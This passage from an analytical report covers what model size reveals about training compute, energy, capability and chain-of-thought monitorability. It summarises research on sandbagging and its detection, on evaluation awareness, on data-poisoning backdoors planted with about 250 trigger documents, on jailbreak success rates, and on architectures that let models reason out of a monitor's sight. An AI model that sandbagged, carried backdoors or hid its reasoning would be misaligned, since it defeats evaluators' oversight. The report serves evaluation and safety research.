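All four designs have the same parameter count, but only the one without repeated layers stays below 10²⁵ FLOP. An evaluator who knew that the block ran four times would still be uncertain about the training compute by a factor of about 1.7. The number of backward loops is a training setting that can't be inferred from the matrix shapes, so the evaluator has to get it from the developer's documentation or training code.

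Looping can also make a smaller model take more compute to train than a larger one. In one comparison by Xiong and colleagues, a model with 344 million parameters and two fully trained loops predicted text slightly better than an ordinary model with 471 million. It took 8 per cent more compute to train, despite having 27 per cent fewer parameters. The largest model in the study had only 919 million parameters, but the counting rule is arithmetic and should hold at any scale.

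### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers a single training run on a fixed set of tokens. Developers usually then train the model further with reinforcement learning, where it also generates the answers it learns from. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. In the worked example, about 3 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, each generated once and learned from once, would bring the model's total above 10²⁵ operations. Readers cannot work out from Large 4's published size how much compute its extra three weeks of reinforcement learning took.

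Developers also use compute to generate synthetic training data and to run training that they later abandon. Whether an estimate should include this compute depends on its purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider assessing whether its model poses systemic risk should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute for all 100.

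Providers need not count compute for evaluations, for generating publicly accessible data, or for research that contributed only what staff learned from it. The last exclusion presumably covers most failed runs. Providers also do not count the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold even if its parent was far above it. An outsider's 6ND estimate for the smaller model would also miss the parent's compute.

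### The Commission's thresholds and estimation methods

The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They use three compute thresholds:

- **10²³ FLOP.** A model above this level that can generate language, or images or video from text, is normally a general-purpose model.
- **10²⁵ FLOP.** The Act itself sets this level for the presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will, and report the estimate to two significant figures.
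- **One third of the original model's training compute.** A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than this.

The last threshold gives downstream companies a reason to want the original developer's figures. If a company cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Suppose a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model. A company that knew this could use up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model before taking on a provider's duties, while one that could not know or estimate it would reach the limit at 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a ninth as much.

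Providers can choose how to estimate compute. In the hardware-based approach, they multiply the number of chips by the time in use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. For example, the Commission estimates that training a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation. This approach needs no information about the model's design, but usually only the developer has the usage records.

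In the architecture-based approach, providers multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For some large dense language models, the Commission offers the shortcut C ≈ 6PD, where P is the *total* number of parameters. Using the shortcut for a mixture-of-experts model would repeat the mistake in the worked example. The Commission's test for "large" is also too easy to pass. It compares the number of parameters with the context length, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compare the model's width with the context length. Almost any language model has billions of parameters and would pass the Commission's test, even if its training sequences were long enough for attention to account for most of the compute.

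Whichever method it uses, a provider needs to believe that its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent, and should document its assumptions. In the worked example, a 30 per cent margin around the estimate of 8.8 × 10²⁴ gives a range of 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.15 × 10²⁵, which includes the threshold.

To justify the 10²³ threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. Only the largest, with 3.8 billion, falls below the threshold, because its developer trained it on just 3.3 trillion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion. At least among models of this size, evaluators can infer rather little about training compute from a parameter count without a token count.

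### Estimates for closed models

For most closed models, outsiders do not know the active parameter count, the number of loops or the number of tokens. They also do not know how many chips the developer used or for how long. Outside estimates of a model's size introduce their own errors.

Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, based on data from mid-2025, shows how much the available inputs affect compute estimates. Seven of the estimates use parameter count and dataset size, and Epoch AI grades six of these as high-precision. It gives the same grade to its estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, which uses training time, available hardware and the company's statements. It gives no figure for eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lists them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

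For several other models, such as GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. It fitted a curve for each test relating score to compute, using models whose compute was known, then used the curves to estimate the undisclosed model's compute. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. All the estimates made this way are graded low-precision. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models, because they use extra compute when answering, which changes the relationship between training compute and scores.

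This leaves a large gap for the models of 2026, which are mostly reasoning models. In July 2026, Epoch AI's site still listed xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That probably reflects what developers have disclosed since then more than how much compute they have used. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running finished models). Company totals limit how large any single training run could be, but they don't show how a company divided its training capacity between models.

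The 10²⁵ threshold will probably become less selective. The 2025 forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. As more models exceed the threshold by a wide margin, a factor-of-two error in estimating compute will less often change a model's classification, though it will still matter for comparing models.

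### Energy use

An estimate of training compute also gives a rough estimate of training energy. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for an H100, the 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the worked example would take about 5 million hours of chip time. If each chip draws 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, training would use 5 to 7.5 gigawatt-hours. The AI Act similarly allows a provider that does not know its model's energy consumption to base the figure in its documentation on the computing resources used.

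The energy used to answer a query depends only on the forward pass, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token the model writes. Josh You (2025), in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, assumed that GPT-4o had 100 billion active parameters and that a typical answer was 500 tokens long, or 10¹⁴ operations in total. An H100 running at a tenth of its peak speed would take about a second to do this. Drawing roughly 1,050 watts, it would use 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the 3 watt-hours often quoted for a ChatGPT query. The parameter count was a guess because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size.

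The same calculation gives 0.14 watt-hours with Large 4's 49 billion active parameters, but wrongly gives 3.1 watt-hours with its total parameter count. The total still has some effect on energy use, because holding a large model in memory can take many chips, which makes it harder to keep them all busy.

Other 2025 estimates for short queries are close to You's. Oviedo and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference*, put the median at 0.34 watt-hours for models with more than 200 billion parameters, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.18 and 0.67. Jegham and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated about 0.4 watt-hours for a short GPT-4o query. The studies make similar assumptions about hardware, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Estimates for longer queries are much higher and further apart. Oviedo and colleagues got 4.3 watt-hours for queries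 with 15 times as many tokens, and Jegham and colleagues estimated more than 33 for a long prompt to o3.

Direct measurements suggest that a model's size is only one of several large influences on its energy use. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung et al., 2026) measured 46 generative models on Nvidia chips and found that the type of task could change a language model's energy use by a factor of 25, and that how fully the chips were used could change it by a factor of three to five. An evaluator who knows only the active parameter count could easily misestimate energy use by more than a factor of ten.

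A developer can measure its own systems' energy use directly, without guessing at model size, hardware or utilisation. In August 2025 Google reported, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues), that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. That figure includes the AI chips, the processors and memory that support them, idle backup machines and data-centre overhead such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips, as many earlier studies did, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. For its own service, Google's figure is probably better than anything an outsider could calculate.

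However, outsiders cannot verify Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for the median prompt, because Google did not publish how long the median prompt and answer were, or how energy use varied across prompts. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would probably understate total energy use, since the median does not reflect how much energy the longest queries use. If Google published the active parameter counts of the models behind the apps and the typical number of tokens, evaluators could at least check whether the figure was plausible.

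## Predicting capability and risk from model size

Larger models usually score higher on tests than smaller ones built in the same way. Evaluators who know a new model's size can therefore estimate its score before they test it, and look for an explanation if the result is far off. This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score could mean that the model is harmless or that the evaluator failed to bring out what it can do.

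### Comparing a model with its smaller relatives

To predict a new model's score, an evaluator tests several smaller models from the same family, using the same questions, prompts and tools. They plot the scores against size, fit a curve, and extend it to the new model's size. They normally use a logarithmic scale for size because each doubling tends to add a similar amount to the score.

In this invented example, a developer has released four dense models, and an evaluator has given all four the same test.

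| Parameters | Score (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 18% |
| 4 billion | 31% |
| 16 billion | 41% |
| 64 billion | 54% |

The best-fitting straight line rises by 11.8 points with each fourfold increase in size, so it predicts 65.5 per cent for a new model with 256 billion parameters. The four scores lie close to the line, but because there are so few, the 95 per cent prediction range runs from about 59 to 72 per cent. Scores can't pass 100 per cent, so near the top of a test the evaluator would need an S-shaped curve.

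Suppose the new model scores 48 per cent. On the line, that score corresponds to about 33 billion parameters, an eighth of the model's real size. The evaluator may have elicited the model badly, for example by allowing it too little time to reason. The model may also have underperformed on purpose or been trained on too few tokens. A score of 80 per cent would correspond to about 1.4 trillion parameters. In that case, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have found a better training method. The line doesn't show which explanation is correct.

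The comparison also depends on architecture. If the new model were a mixture-of-experts model with 256 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, the line would predict 65.5 per cent from the total count and 40 per cent from the active count. A score of 48 would be far below the first prediction and clearly above the second. Neither comparison would be reliable, because a line fitted to dense models may not apply to a mixture-of-experts model.

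Training compute tracks capability closely across model families. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 14 capability tests into one score for each of 24 base models (models with no further training after pretraining) and 22 chat models. The score had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute in both groups. They estimated compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

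METR used release dates for a similar comparison when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. It measured the model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. The result, about 2 hours 42 minutes, lay between the predictions of two trends fitted to earlier models. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it says it did not verify, that the result was consistent with the increase in effective training compute. With the model's active parameter count and token count, METR could have made at least a rough check itself. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which is wide enough that a moderate shortfall could go undetected.

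METR's template for a company safety policy commits the developer to fitting scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed set risk thresholds.

### Explaining a surprising score

Elicitation can change an evaluation result by a large factor. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with several scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work on long tasks. The preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon was under an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's default. An evaluator who had used only the Codex scaffold might have thought the model was much weaker than it was. An expected score based on the model's size would have given that evaluator a reason to try another scaffold.

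Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, is harder to establish. One approach borrows from tests psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions and did not systematically avoid the correct answers, so the method has little to detect.

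*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a test for evaluators who have access to a model's weights. They add small random changes to the parameters and repeat the evaluation. According to the paper, these changes should not make an ordinary model much better, so a marked improvement suggests that the model was hiding an ability. Evaluators with only black-box access can't run this test, so for them an expected score based on size is one of the few warning signs that don't depend on the model's own behaviour.

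A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell which questions are tests, so it would help to know whether larger models are better at this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claimed that they are, based on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. It excluded the Qwen family because of anomalous results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) then found no uniform trend across 11 models in three families, including Qwen 2.5. As models grew in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use either rose and then fell or simply weakened. Size is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will recognise a test.

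A score higher than a model's size predicts is easier to investigate if the evaluator can write new questions, since leaked answers won't help the model on those. The developer's documents are seldom enough to explain the score, as Islam and Zaman's audit showed.

### Memorisation

Larger models can reproduce more of their training data, which matters to evaluators checking for private or copyrighted text. The usual test is to give a model the beginning of a training document and check whether it continues word for word. The review *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) traces the link with size to 2021 work that found memorisation grew in proportion to the logarithm of model size. *RECAP* (2025), which introduces a method for extracting copyrighted books, reports that every method it compared recovered more text from larger models, and clearly more from GPT-4.1 than from GPT-4.1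 Nano.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that memorisation increased with the number of parameters and decreased with the amount of training data. Once the data was large enough and free of duplicates, the model's general ability to predict text explained all the successful extractions. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separated memorisation from this general ability by discounting passages that a model could produce because they were likely anyway. Larger models had more extractable passages and more truly memorised ones, but the share of extractable passages that were truly memorised generally fell with size. An evaluator can expect a larger model to reproduce more text, but can't assume that it memorised all of it.

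### Persuasion

Persuasiveness also increases with scale, but other factors can easily outweigh the effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group. Across the models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with an extra 1.59 percentage points of opinion change (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13).

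Two versions of GPT-4o, which the study treats as equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect in a direct comparison. That is slightly more than the study's curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version also outperformed GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several candidate replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for Llama-3.1-8B. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

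The study measured scale in compute, and its compute estimates for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5-72B, two models of similar size, differ by nearly a factor of five.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add documents to a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Larger models train on more data, so researchers had often assumed that attackers would need proportionally more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

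"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples" reports experiments on dense models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, usually trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. Each configuration was run three times, for a total of 72 models. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

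The number of documents an attacker needed therefore stayed about the same while the amount of clean data grew more than twentyfold. If this continues at larger scales, size offers no protection, and large models may be easier to attack because their developers collect data from more places. But the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

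An evaluator can't infer anything about backdoors from a parameter count. Ordinary tests are also likely to miss them, because the test questions won't contain the trigger.

### Robustness to adversarial prompts

Early evidence on whether larger models resist attacks better was mixed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used an attack that appends a computer-optimised string of tokens to the input. Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted the attack better on some tasks but not on others. In film-review classification, the attack fooled the smallest model (7.6 million parameters) almost every time and the largest (about 12 billion) less than 20 per cent of the time. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

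Qwen2.5 chat models, which had received safety training, became steadily harder to attack as they grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from each safety-training example. If so, larger models benefit more from safety training, but size does little to protect a model that hasn't had it.

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, covered a wider range of sizes. Pal gave twelve models 400 harmful requests each, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts (text written to get around a model's safeguards). The table shows how often nine of the models complied.

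| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | With jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion total, about 13 billion active | 6.0% | 41.0% |
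| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion total | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Within the Qwen and Llama families, the success rate of jailbreaks fell steeply as model size increased. Size was much less informative across families. For example, Phi-3.5-mini complied with jailbreaks less than half as often as Llama-3.2-3B, which is only slightly smaller.

Mixtral-8x7B looks weak for a model with 47 billion parameters. A line through the results for the two larger Qwen models, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts about 20 per cent at 47 billion parameters and 41 per cent at 13 billion, Mixtral's active count. Pal measured 41 per cent for Mixtral, so the active count may be the better guide for this model. One match proves little, though, and DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, did as well as the dense 72-billion model.

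Pal acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of how the models ran. The small models ran locally with parameters quantized to 4 bits, while the large ones ran on hosted services with different settings. The paper is also a preprint by one independent researcher, so the steepness of the trend is less certain than its direction.

Larger models seem to resist harmless changes in wording better, but only up to a point. *FLUKE* (2025) altered maths problems and measured how much this disrupted Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Disruption from spelling changes fell from 10 per cent in the smallest model to 2 per cent in the other two. Disruption from negation was 22, 17 and 18 per cent, from the smallest model to the largest.

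### The Densing Law

The main objection to using size as a reference is that developers keep getting more capability out of each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with the same kind of comparison as in the invented example. They trained a set of small reference models and fitted a curve relating size to test performance. A model's "effective parameter size" is the size at which the reference curve reaches that model's score, and its capability density is:

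density = effective parameter size ÷ actual parameter size

In the invented example, the model that scored 48 per cent has an effective size of 33 billion parameters and a density of 0.13, and the one that scored 80 per cent has a density of about 5.5. Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models using five common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a more recent figure of about 3.5 months.

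At that rate, the densest models would match the performance of year-old ones with about an eleventh of the parameters. An evaluator who compared a new model with a curve from a year earlier could see a large excess in performance that reflected only ordinary progress in training. A sandbagging model could also go unnoticed, because its reduced score might still look good for its size.

The 3.5-month figure is only a rough guide. It describes the densest model at each date, and a typical model may lag well behind. Xiao and colleagues say the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models, and some of the gain on older public tests may come from leaked questions. Li illustrates the trend with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, but a tenfold gain over three years is a doubling only about every 11 months. The trend also seems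 not to hold for factual knowledge, which Li says still depends on total size.

### Distillation, post-training and longer reasoning

People often cite distillation as another reason why small models can perform like large ones. Xiao and colleagues compared some distilled and pruned models with their originals (pruning removes parameters from a finished model) and found that the smaller versions were usually less capable for their size. So distillation does not reliably make a model more capable than its size predicts. Howe and colleagues suspect that training on text written by larger models is one reason why robustness varied less with size in the Qwen2.5 family than in the older Pythia family.

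Post-training is a bigger problem for the method, as the two versions of GPT-4o show. A persuasiveness curve that included only one of them would give a misleading prediction for the other, even if the evaluator knew their sizes exactly.

Modern models can also improve their answers by reasoning for longer, so the same model can score differently depending on how many tokens it is allowed to use. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found that the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. Evaluators can give every model the same token limit, or raise the limit until scores stop rising, but they can't learn from a published parameter count which limit a developer used for its own results.

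GPT-5 shows how capability can advance without the increases in scale behind earlier models. *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes a comment that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as their predecessors, but GPT-5 did not. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, still called GPT-5's capabilities "somewhat above-trend".

### When size still helps

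Defenders of the method can reply that evaluators should compare models only within a family, where the training recipe is similar. The persuasion study supports this. Among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had post-trained identically, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models post-trained by their own developers, the estimate was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), so other differences between the models obscured any effect of scale.

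However, developers can change the data, post-training and architecture between releases in a commercial family, and may distil the small models from the large ones. An outsider who doesn't know about these changes can't tell whether a curve is valid, and the developer's own staff are much better placed to fit one. For a closed model, an evaluator would learn more from a private briefing on the sizes and training details of several related models than from one published parameter count, which isn't enough to fit a curve.

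Adding training compute and release date also improves the comparison. Compute reflects the amount of training data, which size does not, and the release date accounts for average progress in methods. Once an evaluator has both, size probably adds little to a forecast of general capability. Size is still useful when the developer does not disclose the number of training tokens, and for questions about memorisation, where parameter count matters directly.

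### What a parameter count shows on its own

Without a date, an architecture or any related models, a parameter count is weak evidence about capability. An evaluator can expect a dense model with 70 billion parameters to outperform one with 1 billion of the same age, but shouldn't put much confidence in a smaller gap. A few months' progress or better post-training could easily offset a two- or threefold difference in size. If it's unclear whether the counts refer to total or active parameters, even a tenfold difference between two models may mean little.

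Parameter count is more informative about how much a model can store. Larger models are more likely to be able to reproduce training text, so evaluators have reason to test them more thoroughly for leaks of private or copyrighted material. Evaluators can also expect a safety-trained model with hundreds of billions of parameters to resist known jailbreaks better than a very small one, but Phi-3.5-mini and Mixtral-8x7B show that this expectation is unreliable for any particular model.

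A low parameter count is not a good reason to skip a safety test. One method made Llama-3.1-8B about as persuasive as a leading commercial model without changing its size, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try something similar.

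## How architecture affects whether a model's reasoning can be read

Most leading models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers monitor this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour, often using another model. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing or intends from its chain of thought and actions. It depends partly on training and partly on architecture, which limits how much a model can work out without writing anything down. An evaluator can learn very little about that limit from a parameter count.

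### Why ordinary transformers write down long reasoning

In an ordinary transformer, information moves up from layer to layer and, through attention, from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model outputs a token, which then becomes input to the first layer on the next pass.

Suppose a model with 32 layers has to update a number a thousand times, and each update depends on the one before. The model can do a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel, but each layer can advance the sequence only a little. Unless there is a shortcut, the model has to write down intermediate results, where a monitor can read them, and continue from them in the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites results from complexity theory that support this. Under widely believed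 conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size cannot solve some problems that a computer can solve efficiently step by step, including a standard form of planning. These results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show which tasks require a particular model to write down intermediate results.

Developers can loosen this constraint in several ways. A looped transformer repeats some of its layers, so it can do more steps of a calculation between tokens, though it still writes a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT (2024), the model skips the tokens and feeds the numbers from its last layer back into its first. Such a model could in principle take a thousand steps without producing anything people can read. Agents could also share internal memory by storing their activations or sending them to each other instead of text, so one agent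 could continue a line of reasoning that another had started.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed opaque serial depth in March 2026 as a measure of how far a model can reason out of sight. They treat everything the model does for a prompt as one large circuit, a network of simple operations joined by wires. They mark some points in the circuit as readable. These always include the input and output text and, for an ordinary model, every token of the chain of thought. For each readable point, they ask how many operations in a row the model needs to compute it from earlier readable points. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these numbers:

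opaque serial depth = max over readable points u of (min over circuits C that compute u of the longest path in C)

The definition uses the minimum depth because many circuits can compute the same function, and a wasteful one shouldn't make a model look deep. The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a huge table of stored answers, which is very shallow, could replace any model. Counting layers would be simpler, but "layer" has no fixed meaning, and an attention block takes more sequential steps than a plain matrix multiplication.

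Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth by writing out the model's actual computation and counting the operations on the longest path. Each operation can combine at most two numbers or apply a simple function to one. A multiplication therefore adds 1 to the depth. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, because the circuit adds them in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, until one number remains.

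Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies and applies an activation function, which gives a depth of 2. Each unit in the second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), bringing the depth to 6. The output unit multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), bringing it to 9.

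They did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, so summing across the width takes 11 rounds. In 22 of the layers, the attention blocks look back at only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four look at the whole text, and at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens each has a depth of 181. The embedding, final normalisation and output steps add 48:

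22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Depth per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 188 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and nearly all of the increase in depth comes from its additional layers.

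Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates the bound in seconds from the architecture, without the trained weights. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28 per cent higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways of shortening the circuit.

The formulas for other designs show that architecture can matter much more than size. Ignoring slow-growing terms for width and text length, the depth grows roughly as follows.

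| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | layers |
| Looped transformer | layers × loops |
| Recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token | layers + tokens |
| Latent reasoning | layers × latent steps |
| Internal memory that persists between queries | no limit set by the architecture |

If a model like Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 latent steps before writing anything, the bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

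### The mixture-of-experts result

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active and 91 billion total parameters and got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones.

This comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two models differ in much more than their experts. The mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and the Gemma model has 48, which accounts for a factor of 1.7 out of 2.75. The mixture-of-experts model was also measured at 512 tokens and Gemma at its maximum of 128,000, though by the paper's formula text length changes Gemma's depth by less than 2 per cent. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from other details, such as width and Gemma's extra normalisation steps.

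Later figures from the same program suggest the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts Gemma 4 26B and only 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. One bound may be looser than the other, but an evaluator who knows only that a model is a mixture of experts still shouldn't assume that it is shallow.

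### Deciding what counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of "readable." They suggest that an evaluator either test whether an observer who sees only those points can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or look at how the developer trained the model. If the model learned to produce text by imitating people, its words should keep their ordinary meanings, but this becomes less likely the harder the developer trains it to use the text purely for solving problems.

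DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, shows how much can turn on this decision. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, in up to 48 passes. Between passes it hands on the current draft, which people can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which they can't read directly. Engels and colleagues found that if those numbers count as opaque, the upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, so the higher figure is about three times too large for ordinary use.)

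To find out which figure was fairer, Engels and colleagues restricted the numbers passed between steps so that they could carry information only about tokens the model considered at least 3 per cent likely at each position. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. The researchers then looked at the tokens that survived this filter in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest passes, more than 85 per cent matched or resembled the final text at or near that position. Most of the information passed between steps was apparently guesses about the answer, which people can interpret.

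They also compared how well a monitor could infer facts about each model's reasoning from its text, and found DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 similarly monitorable. This may be partly because DiffusionGemma wrote many blocks in order during the tests, so it passed information between them as ordinary text. Within a block, it sometimes used steps that did not appear in the final text. For example, when they asked it to continue a number sequence and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold", it sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms and then overwrote it.

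### Redwood Research's version

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, has tried to replace most of this judgement with a rule. In November 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposed that a point counts as readable only if pretraining has taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images. The developer must also not have added outputs without a meaning people can understand, or changed the model to treat those outputs as some other kind of data. A developer can check these conditions from the architecture, the training plan and the intended deployment, so it can work out the depth before training the model.

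The two versions give different results for some real designs. In some experimental models, each reasoning step passes on a weighted blend of several candidate tokens, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count as readable but Sheffield and colleagues would not. Redwood's rule is stricter about architecture, and gives DiffusionGemma a high depth whatever later tests show about its internal numbers. It is more lenient about training, since its figure would stay the same even if a model's chain of thought turned into gibberish during reinforcement learning.

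Sheffield and colleagues also count operations differently, treating any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, which shortens the longest path. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Google DeepMind calculated for the same model. Depth figures are therefore comparable only when calculated by the same method.

For an ordinary transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give an approximation, with each logarithm rounded up:

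depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

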